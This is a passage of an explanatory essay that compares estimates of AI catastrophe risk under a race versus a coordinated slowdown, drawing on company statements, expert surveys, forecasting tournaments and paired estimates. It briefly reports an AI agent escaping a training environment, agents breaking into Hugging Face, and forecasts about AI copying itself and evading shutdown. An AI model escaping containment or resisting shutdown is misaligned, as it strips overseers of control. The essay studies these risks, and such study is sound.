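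This reasoning compares racing with unilateral restraint, whereas a treaty would replace racing with coordination. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher puts the risk at 25% if Anthropic stays in the race, 28% if it drops out while less careful rivals carry on, and 5% if everybody slows down together. This person would keep working at Anthropic because dropping out would add 3 points of risk, and would also sign every petition for a slowdown because coordination would remove 20. So these companies' continued racing is very little evidence that their leaders think coordination would achieve little. Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma.

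Amodei believes in the smaller of the two gaps. He writes that Anthropic was meant to make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company, by developing safety methods that others copy. One way this happens, he says, is that new employees tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Whether the net effect is positive depends on the 25% and the 28%, and he gives no figures for either.

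Stanciuc reports Coxon's objection that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone, which doesn't depend on those figures. Coxon thought the remedy might require a temporary ban on improving the capabilities of models. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", but he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. The two men may well give similar odds for the race and still want very different policies.

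Many of their colleagues hold views somewhere in between. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down automated AI research. They argue that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the tools to slow down together don't yet exist. If so, coordination soon is unlikely, and the signatories' headline risk estimates probably give it little weight and are close to their estimates for a race. One comment published with the statement warns that a slowdown works only if it is international and that a bad one "can make things worse".

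### What the companies have given up

The companies' actions offer some check on their leaders' statements. On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei announced that for the first 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and a first small step, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the postponement was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment.

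Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI development to stop, was almost speechless at the 14 days. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

Häggström optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow the start of full self-improvement. Six voluntary waits of 14 days would total 84 days, much less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes waits of 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind everyone. Six of those would total 360 to 540 days, or about a year to a year and a half. On this rough count, the legal waits would provide the time he says is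 needed, and the voluntary waits about a sixth to a quarter as much. Both counts are generous, because researchers could keep using older models during each wait.

The difference is about what one would expect from someone who thinks a coordinated slowdown is worth a lot and a unilateral one not much, but also from someone who wants credit for caution without giving up much. OpenAI's record is similar. Constantin reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost" in OpenAI's own words. Scribner describes earlier pauses at both companies, which ended once they had put new safeguards in place. None of these pauses was on the scale of even the shortest delay in *AI 2040*, except perhaps Anthropic's six weeks, which is a little longer than the month that Plan C requires.

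### Marketing or confession?

Some people think the figures are advertising. Axios reports that many readers saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing", which suggests that a product that could end the world must be very powerful. The post came weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation that might reach $2 trillion. Quartz had already described an essay Amodei published in January 2026 as partly "a positioning statement". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 in that essay but thought the world was now "considerably closer to real danger".

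Insiders were giving such warnings long before there was anything to sell, which counts against reading them as marketing. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic, and Hinton and others have given similar odds for years. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving before any had vested, as paddo notes. He denies that his warning was a "marketing stunt", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The warning would also be a strange way to advertise. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

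Incentives can also lead executives to give lower numbers. Coxon says that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express their fear in private. If so, Amodei's public 25% might be lower than the figure he would give in private. Outsiders can't tell whether the upward or downward pressure is stronger, and Hubinger's "more than" is consistent with either.

A commercial motive is a more plausible explanation for the gap than for the headline estimate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A coordinated slowdown would tend to keep the companies in their present order, which suits the leader. 黄 adds that only a few giants can afford outside evaluation and constant monitoring, so the rules might leave the market to them. Ronacher suspects much the same.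 He thinks only Anthropic and OpenAI matter, and notes that METR has close ties to both. He would rather let everyone have the models, and he doesn't expect humanity to have much to worry about even if nobody slows down.

Amodei says that slowing down together would help a great deal and that slowing down alone would help very little. The head of a leading company has a financial reason to say this, but a sincere person in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same, so his motives are a poor guide to whether he is right. Investors' reactions don't settle the question either. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the 14-day wait and the delayed model, so in this case caution didn't cost the company much on the stock market. Altman's position looks more expensive. According to 黄, he called it unwise to list OpenAI on the stock market in 2026 while safety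 problems were piling up, at a time when Anthropic was preparing its own listing.

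## What do surveys and forecasting tournaments show?

Surveys and forecasting tournaments put one question to dozens or thousands of people, most of whom have less at stake than the handful of AI company heads, who have a commercial interest in how their estimates sound. The organisers usually publish the wording and the spread of answers. The results show how worried various groups are about AI, but much less about how far the risk depends on racing, because most organisers asked only for an overall estimate.

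### AI researchers

The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from the research group AI Impacts, where Katja Grace led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues responded, about 15% of those invited, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In answer to one version of the extinction question, 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is more than three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers.

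AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median doubled to 10%, according to Globaia, but this may not reflect a large change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so many researchers probably said exactly 5% and many others exactly 10%. The median can then jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people near the middle raise their estimates. The second sample was also smaller and may have included a different mix of researchers.

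In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, says he regrets taking part in the survey. He objects that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when it could do it. Grace replies that it's important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

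Van Erven's complaint about vagueness also applies to politics, because the question didn't mention a race or an agreement, leaving each researcher to guess how governments and companies would behave.

Survey questions about the speed of AI development have asked researchers what they want. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents disagreed over whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity's future. In a survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten researchers said that developers shouldn't build AI as quickly as possible, while 29% favoured pushing ahead. Those who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely to want speed. By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

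The two questions don't measure the same thing, because a person who opposes building AI as fast as possible may be happy with the current pace. The results therefore don't establish a trend by themselves, though there may well be one after the incidents of summer 2026. Someone can also want a slowdown because of unemployment or misinformation and think it would do nothing about misalignment.

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% put existential risk first. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, since someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could easily be more worried about something they consider nearly certain.

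### People who already work on the risk

People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to make their answers public. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

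The wording didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would count. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One didn't count futures in which humanity's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was quite likely, and not necessarily bad.

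The organisers didn't ask about a race, a slowdown or a treaty, but some respondents had plainly assumed a race. One said that competition between companies and countries would lead to superintelligence, and that humans couldn't keep control of something far more capable than themselves. The survey also asked where the field should spend more money, and one attendee wanted to add a slowdown or pause as a category because they found the full-speed alternatives so fragile.

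A critic argued that the survey's organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent believers in those ideas, and then polled them. The critic guessed that such people account for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

Another critic named five groups with their own outlooks, including MIRI's circle, the movement for a pause, and people around Anthropic, whom the critic considers more favourable to racing. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented. Representation matters more for a pair of estimates, one for racing and one for coordination, than for a single overall estimate, because MIRI's circle and Anthropic's disagree about racing in particular. Even if the organisers had asked for both numbers, the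 typical gap between them would have depended heavily on who was invited.

*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* describes a 2021 survey sent directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Five other organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, passed the survey on to staff who worked on long-term questions. People who leave an AI company may, like MIRI's researchers, be more worried about AI than most.

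Self-selection also affects surveys of audiences. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, people answered a version of the AI Impacts question before the talks began. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference to who chose to come, but also notes that the question's wording had changed, with "unimpeded" added in brackets. This brings the question somewhat closer to asking about a world without restraint. Asking the same audience a second version, with restraint, would have been useful.

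### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute took more trouble over its numbers than any survey does. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and the rest experts. They made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, argued, revised their numbers and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for good reasoning as well as for accuracy. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

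| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 humans left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes for accuracy, so it used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Each forecaster also predicted how the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and closer predictions earned better scores. The idea is that someone who can predict other thoughtful people's conclusions probably has good judgement.

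The best scorers by this measure were the least worried about human extinction from AI by 2100. The top fifth of superforecasters put its probability at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, who numbered only five, put it at 0.24%. The superforecasters scored higher because they predicted each other well, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Nobody has shown that the method picks out people who are right about the distant future. Todd, an AI writer, also found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than experts did (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

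Like Ord's 1 in 10 estimate, the forecasts already include some guess about how people will respond. Some teams wrote that regulation would keep the risk down. Others expected regulation to fail, or expected too little investment in safety because everyone benefits from it and nobody wants to pay. The medians don't show these disagreements about coordination.

The tournament had no conditional questions about extinction caused by AI, but the institute included some in a follow-up survey, which 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts answered. It asked them to assume either that world output had grown by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, or that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by then. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or has a comparable effect.

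| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Growth above 15% by 2070 | 1% | 3% |

The figures in the top row differ from the tournament's because they cover only the people who took the follow-up. The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI, and the experts' tripled. The rise may not all be due to AI risk, because the follow-up question was about extinction from any cause, while the tournament's was about extinction caused by AI.

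These conditions specify what AI can do, but not whether it was developed in a race. One more question, asking the same people to assume that the US and China had signed a verified agreement to develop AI slowly, would have produced about a hundred paired estimates, mostly from people who don't work with the *AI 2040* team.

### Later forecasts, by people and by machines

The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent expert panel is less worried than the experts in the 2022 tournament. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the panel's estimates for an AI-related catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The tournament's AI experts gave 0.35% and 5%, which are comparable if both groups had the same sort of catastrophe in mind. The post contrasts the panel's estimates with Amodei's 25%, which it wrongly describes as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

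The panel's estimate of 5% by 2050, which assumes rapid AI progress, is two and a half times its 2% estimate. This is some evidence that experts think rapid progress is dangerous, but it doesn't measure the effect of racing. A race usually speeds AI up, but an unexpected discovery at a careful company would too, and a race between laggards could be slow and still leave no time for safety.

In September 2026 the institute began asking AI models for forecasts as well. Each week, several frontier language models search the web and submit a probability with a short rationale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that the models also forecast how the risk would change if AI capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected. The slower case is closer to an agreed slowdown than anything in the tournament, but progress could slow for other reasons,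 such as a chip shortage or methods that stop working. An agreement differs from these causes because it would give developers time they had planned to spend on safety, and because it could collapse.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 AI Impacts question. The typical answer, 10%, matches the human median from the 2024 round. The models' training text includes earlier surveys and much debate about them, so their answers are far from independent.

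### What officials would risk for the lead

A survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, does address racing. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 people how much danger they would accept in return for AI leadership. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. About 87% of the respondents worked for the US government or had done so, including retired generals and former under secretaries.

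The median respondent put the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) misstated this as 33% of respondents expecting it to happen. Respondents thought mass death was much less likely. Only 26% gave a 10% or higher chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many respondents evidently think AI could escape human control without killing many people, or took "outside human control" to include something as limited as one stray agent.

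The respondents then chose the highest risk of catastrophe that society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership. About 35% set the limit below 1%, 12% set it at 20% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to choose. Of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, 45% thought the risk was above their limit and 16% put it in the same range as their limit. The survey's headline figure of "61 percent" combines these two groups, which total 34 of the 111 respondents.

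Nobody asked these officials how much lower the risk would be if the US gave up the lead, or agreed with China to slow down. An official might be willing to accept a 1% risk but think the actual risk is 10%. If it would still be 10% with China in the lead, giving up the lead would not reduce it, and this official might reasonably vote to keep racing. If a treaty would reduce it to 2%, the same official would have a strong reason to support one. Some officials may also worry about war, since 54% thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the two countries.

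The sample probably leans towards people concerned about AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations through professional networks and by recommendation, and they accept that people who see AI as an important policy issue may be over-represented. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, organised a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it's safe. On the other hand, the survey closed before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Tkeshelashvili is sure that the summer's incidents would have affected the answers.

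### Forecasts that depend on a treaty

Conditional forecasts are the natural way to measure how much misalignment risk differs between racing and coordinated development. AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans at ordinary questions, but it is not yet known whether they can answer conditional ones, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chances of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists this first among its open questions.

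Prediction markets, where people bet on events, can also produce conditional forecasts. For example, a site could run two markets on whether an AI disaster will kill a million people by 2040. Shares in both would pay $1 if the disaster happens, but the site would cancel all trades and refund the money in the first market if the US and China don't sign a treaty by 2030, and in the second if they do. If shares traded at 8 cents in the first market and 30 cents in the second, the traders would collectively put the risk at 8% with a treaty and 30% without one.

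The first difficulty is that traders have little reason to correct a wrong price when a treaty is unlikely. For example, a trader who believes the risk with a treaty is 5% might bet against the disaster at 92 cents a share. If the countries sign, each share is worth 95 cents on average, a gain of 3 cents. If a treaty has only a 10% chance, the average gain falls to 0.3 cents, and the trader may have to leave the 92 cents with the site for years. The money would earn more in a savings account. The problem is worse for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings from correctly predicting it.

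The other difficulty would remain even if every trader were rich, patient and well informed, because news of a treaty is itself a sign that alignment may be hard. In this invented example, alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and a treaty lowers the risk substantially either way:

| | Chance of a treaty | Risk with a treaty | Risk without a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 40% | 30% | 60% |
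| Alignment is easy | 10% | 2% | 10% |

Signing a treaty lowers the risk by 30 points if alignment is hard and 8 if it is easy, or 19 on average. But there is now an 80% chance that alignment is hard if the countries sign, and a 40% chance if they don't. The market with a treaty should therefore trade at about 24 cents, and the market without one at 30. The difference between these prices is less than 6 points, under a third of the treaty's true average benefit.

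The Forecasting Research Institute's reciprocal scoring would help with the first difficulty, because forecasters could get their scores immediately, even if no one ever signed a treaty. The second difficulty needs a more carefully worded question. An organiser could ask people to suppose that a treaty came about for reasons unrelated to AI news, such as a change of leader in Beijing, or leave out politics and ask about time instead.

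In a forum argument with supporters of a halt, a defender of a controlled slowdown described a plan to survey the thinkers whom the planners most respected on the question, and to plot the chance of successful alignment against the years of lead time that developers spend on it. The commenter expected a substantial gain from moving from no lead time to years or decades, and thought that only someone very sure that current methods are doomed should reject a slowdown. Such a curve wouldn't depend on how a treaty came about. Lifland's estimates for the plans in *AI 2040* are already a rough version of it from one person. But people who choose respondents for the quality of their thinking may end up choosing those who think as they do, which is similar to what critics said about the Summit.

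A slowdown also needs Chinese agreement, and the officials in the think tank's survey were all based in the US. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying AI experts in both countries about what the risks are and which methods are most promising against each. It predicts that the survey would currently get contradictory answers with no clear majority, but that it might uncover agreement across the border that neither side expected. An international panel is clearly possible, since MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes one in which 272 specialists from 37 countries ranked AI risks by urgency.

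## How far apart are the estimates, and do they rest on separate models?

Surveys and tournaments have mostly asked for a single risk estimate, so comparisons of a race with its alternatives rely on the few people who have given separate estimates for each. The table below lists pairs of estimates from seven people, ordered from the largest odds ratio to the smallest. An odds ratio of 8 means that the odds of catastrophe are eight times as high in a race as in the alternative. The *AI 2040* figures are as Hamamoto reports them, and one of Kokotajlo's two pairs comes from his 80,000 Hours interview.

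| Who | Outcome | Alternative to the race | Race / alternative | Odds ratio | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum essay | Human extinction | One global project | 70% / 5% | 44 | Judgement |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | AI takeover | Ten years of close cooperation | 75% / 7% | 40 | Judgement |
| Kokotajlo, *AI 2040* | Misaligned takeover | Verified slowdown | 90% / 19–30% | 21–38 | Judgement |
| Shlegeris, 2023 | AI takeover | Slower, better-coordinated development | 10–20% / 1% | 11–25 | Judgement; the 1% is a target |
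| niplav's model | Existential catastrophe | Multinational project | 14.7% / 2% | 8.4 | Simulation with guessed inputs |
| Lifland, *AI 2040* | Misaligned takeover | Verified slowdown | 75% / 28% | 7.7 | Judgement |
| Kokotajlo, interview | Loss of control / total catastrophe | Verified slowdown | Over 50% / 15% | At least 5.7 | Judgement |
| Rival to niplav's model | Alignment not solved | A slightly slower US | 75% / 50% | 3 | Calculation with guessed inputs |
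| Greenblatt, *AI 2040* | Misaligned takeover | Verified slowdown | 45% / 19–30% | 1.9–3.5 | Judgement |
| niplav's own view | "Doom" | No race, otherwise unspecified | 60% / 45% | 1.8 | Judgement |
| niplav's model | Existential catastrophe | US drops out, China builds AI alone | 14.7% / 15% | 1.0 | Simulation with guessed inputs |

Hamamoto gives the *AI 2040* authors' individual figures for the slowdown only as a range, so the odds ratios for Kokotajlo and Greenblatt there are also ranges. The ratio in the last row is 1 if the US and China are equally likely to win the race, and about 0.7 if the US has an 84% chance of winning.

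Currie's thesis is left out because its odds ratio ranges from 1 to about 39, depending on the head start one assumes. The forum commenter's guess that safety research could cut takeover risk from 50% to 5% is also left out because it isn't about racing.

### The level of risk and the size of the gap

Lifland's and niplav's estimates of the risk in a race are far apart, but both imply that coordination would cut the odds of a takeover by a similar factor. Lifland puts the risk at 75%, which is odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a takeover. niplav's model puts it at 14.7%, or odds of about 1 to 6, so the odds differ by a factor of 17. A joint project or slowdown cuts the odds by a factor of 7.7 in Lifland's estimates and 8.4 in niplav's. In percentage points the benefits are very different, because the risk falls by 47 points in Lifland's estimates and 13 in niplav's.

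Kokotajlo and Greenblatt disagree in the opposite way. Suppose both put the risk under *AI 2040*'s verified slowdown at 25%, which is within the range given in *AI 2040*. Greenblatt's odds ratio would then be about 2.5 and Kokotajlo's 27. They would agree on how safe the slowdown is, but Kokotajlo's ratio would be eleven times larger because he thinks the race is much riskier.

Across the whole table, the estimates differ more on the level of risk than on how much racing changes it. The odds of catastrophe in a race vary more than fiftyfold, from niplav's 14.7% to Kokotajlo's 90%. The odds ratios vary about 24-fold, leaving out the last row, where the alternative to a race is one country giving up. Some of that variation comes from people answering different questions.

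### How much comes from definitions

Greenblatt's 2025 pair of estimates gives an odds ratio of 40, compared with 7.7 for Lifland's, but the two pairs assume different kinds of race. Greenblatt's 75% is for a race in which developers almost ignore safety. His estimate for the kind of race Lifland has in mind is 45%, which gives an odds ratio of 11.

His 7% also assumes that cooperation lasts, whereas Lifland's 28% allows for collapse. Putting both men's figures on the same footing, with the 22% chance of collapse that Lifland's estimates imply, gives these odds ratios:

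| | If the deal holds | If it might collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 18 | 7.7 |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 11 | 4.6 |

When the estimates are adjusted to measure the same thing, the fivefold difference shrinks to a factor of about 1.7, with Lifland expecting more from the deal. The adjustment is crude because it uses one forecaster's estimate of how often deals collapse to correct another's estimate of what deals achieve. After the adjustment, Greenblatt's 4.6 is still above the 1.9–3.5 implied by his figures for *AI 2040*, so he may also have changed his mind.

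For Lifland at least, the choice of outcome changes the level of risk much more than it changes the gap between the race and the slowdown. He gives a great future a 10% chance in a race and a 42% chance under the slowdown, so the chances of something worse are 90% and 58%. These are far above his takeover figures, especially under the slowdown, but the odds ratio between the two scenarios is 6.5, close to the 7.7 for takeover.

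One person's estimates can vary widely depending on which outcome they cover. In a set of estimates published together in 2023, Christiano put the chance that humans build AI systems that take over at 15%, counting everything up to the point when human thinking is basically obsolete. He gave 22% for an AI takeover of any kind and 46% for humanity somehow irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His odds for the last outcome are nearly five times his odds for the first.

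A pair of estimates is hardest to interpret when each is for a different outcome, as in Kokotajlo's interview. Part of his ratio of 5.7 could come from the change in outcome. The true ratio could also be higher, because his "more likely than not" sets only a lower limit for the race.

### The same people and the same plans

Four of these seven people know each other's work very well, so any agreement among the seven is weaker evidence than it would be if they had never met. Greenblatt, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2040* together, and Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt is chief scientist. When the scenario appeared, Shlegeris called it the best summary of the possible plans for preventing an AI catastrophe, according to thezvi.

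These people shared the plans themselves. *AI 2040* labeled its options with letters nine months after Greenblatt did, and the Plan E in Lifland's supplement, a race that spends less than 1% on safety, is nearly the same as Greenblatt's.

Both lists of options run from the most cooperation to the least, so anyone who fills in the probabilities from top to bottom will tend to assign a higher risk at each step. That ordering may well be right, but agreement among people who use the list adds little support for it, since the list's order already encourages it.

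The sources also use similar lengths of time. In 2023 Shlegeris wrote that he would feel much safer if companies automated AI research over a decade instead of a single year. Greenblatt's Plan A lasts about ten years, and *AI 2040* compares a takeoff of about one year in a race with a slowdown that delays superintelligence by ten years. The shared figure may be a coincidence, since a decade is a round number, or it may come from discussions at Redwood.

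More estimates will probably refer to the same scenario in future. Eli Tyre endorsed *AI 2040* as the best available playbook, but explained that this was mainly because so few serious rivals engage with the details. Anyone estimating the risk under coordination has to imagine some form of coordination, and the most detailed one comes from this group.

### How 10–20% came to feel low

Shlegeris has described how the people around him influenced how he interpreted a number. In early 2023 he gave a talk about a company that could build extremely powerful AI and feared that less careful rivals would cause a disaster if it held back. The company would use its existing AIs to help check the next ones, and would test them in situations where they wrongly believed they had a real chance to cause a catastrophe.

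When he published the text, he wrote that he regretted the talk's relaxed tone. He estimated a roughly 10–20% chance of an AI takeover if AI companies followed such a plan and deployed this kind of AI within ten years. He called this totally unacceptable but had not treated it that way in the talk.

Shlegeris gave two explanations for his mistake. His estimate used to be much higher, so 10–20% felt low by comparison. He also spent a lot of time arguing with people whose estimates were far above his, and fell into the habit of defending the plan's chances. He noticed the mistake mainly by talking to Greenblatt and to Beth Barnes, who was working on safety standards for AI companies. He then thought it plausible that worried people should aim for enough coordination to reduce the overall risk to 1%, instead of settling for about 10%.

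By his account, those conversations changed how bad 10–20% seemed to him, but he doesn't say that they changed the estimate itself. His account shows that a specialist can lose track of what a probability means because of who he argues with. Someone who judges 15% to be low when everyone else says 60% may also feel some pull towards 60% when choosing a figure. He could also be pulled the other way, if he is used to being the optimist and has become attached to that role.

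### Different conclusions from similar backgrounds

However, members of the group disagree a great deal. For example, Greenblatt's and Kokotajlo's odds of a takeover under Plan C differ by a factor of more than nine. If members were merely repeating each other, their estimates would be closer together.

They argued about the plan, too. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he had pushed for companies to publish all their research, while some co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. They also disagreed about whether the US should regulate its own companies before approaching China, and outside feedback has since persuaded Kokotajlo that it should. But these disagreements were about how to run a slowdown, and all the authors who gave figures rated a slowdown safer than a race.

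People differ more fundamentally about what ten years of safety work would achieve. Kokotajlo thinks that honest, expert-level AIs could probably finish the work. Soares, who has spent years worrying about the same problem, expects people who work with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. The two men's disagreement is mostly about one stage of the plan, which can matter enormously. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plan needs three stages to work and each has a 90% chance. All three then work 73% of the time. Lower the second to 30% and leave the others alone, and the figure falls to 24%. (A failed stage needn't mean a catastrophe, because governments could extend the pause if they noticed the failure.)

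These numbers rest on more than one model. Kokotajlo and Soares each have a specific account of what goes right or wrong when AIs do alignment research, and new evidence about AI researchers could favour one over the other. *AI 2040* rests on its authors' shared assumption that time, used well, reduces the risk. People who reject that assumption, such as Lee, haven't given pairs of numbers.

### Eight weeks of argument

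*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports a Forecasting Research Institute study of why thoughtful people disagree so much about AI risk. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly to work on the question. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, whom the organisers found through the wider effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that also paid for the study.

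The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, and arguing online and by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the world's population stayed below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year.

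| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| At the end | 0.12% | 20% |

The definition excludes an AI takeover that leaves ten million people alive in a rich, AI-run economy, so the concerned group's 20% isn't comparable with Lifland's 28% or 75%. The organisers also chose the participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups isn't evidence of how common either view is.

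The discussions themselves had little effect. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. These three evidently thought the danger depended partly on how society responds, which is also the idea behind a coordinated slowdown.

### Which questions explained the gap

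Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The simplest was that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other. The researchers found moderate evidence against this, because participants put in many hours and could summarise the other side's arguments well.

Another possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants proposed "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds, and the organisers calculated how much each answer should shift each person's forecast. The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make sceptics, who tended to distrust theoretical arguments, worry more, while concerned participants would worry less if years went by without one. For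 a typical sceptic and concerned participant, learning the answer should narrow their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, roughly 5%.

Few single events would have a much larger effect than this. The study gives the example of a sceptic who starts at 1% and sees a 20% chance of some alarming event. The sceptic's estimate would rise to about 3.4% if the event happened and fall to 0.4% if it didn't. Learning whether it happened would remove, on average, about 9% of the sceptic's total uncertainty, which is one way to measure how informative the answer is.

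The same measure works for a treaty. Suppose someone gives Plan A a 10% chance of being tried and accepts Lifland's risk estimates of 28% if it is tried and 75% otherwise. Learning whether governments try Plan A would remove about 7% of this person's uncertainty. So a forecaster can think a treaty would cut the risk by 47 percentage points and still learn only a modest amount from finding out whether it happens, partly because a treaty is unlikely and partly because 28% is still a lot of risk.

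The two groups also differed on which questions would most change their estimates. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power harmfully. Faster progress on AI capabilities and near-term economic effects, though often discussed, wouldn't have changed many minds. A result from alignment research that reassured a concerned expert might therefore not reassure a superforecaster.

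The later Hugging Face break-in was something like the demonstration the sceptics of 2023 asked for, though it isn't the same as an AI copying itself and evading shutdown, as they might reasonably point out.

### Long-term expectations and worldviews

Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. Their forecasts of disaster were much closer over the long term than for 2100. Asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned 40%. The two groups' odds differ by a factor of about 200 on the original question and 1.6 on this one. Both the deadline and the definition changed, so it's impossible to tell how much each contributed to the narrower gap.

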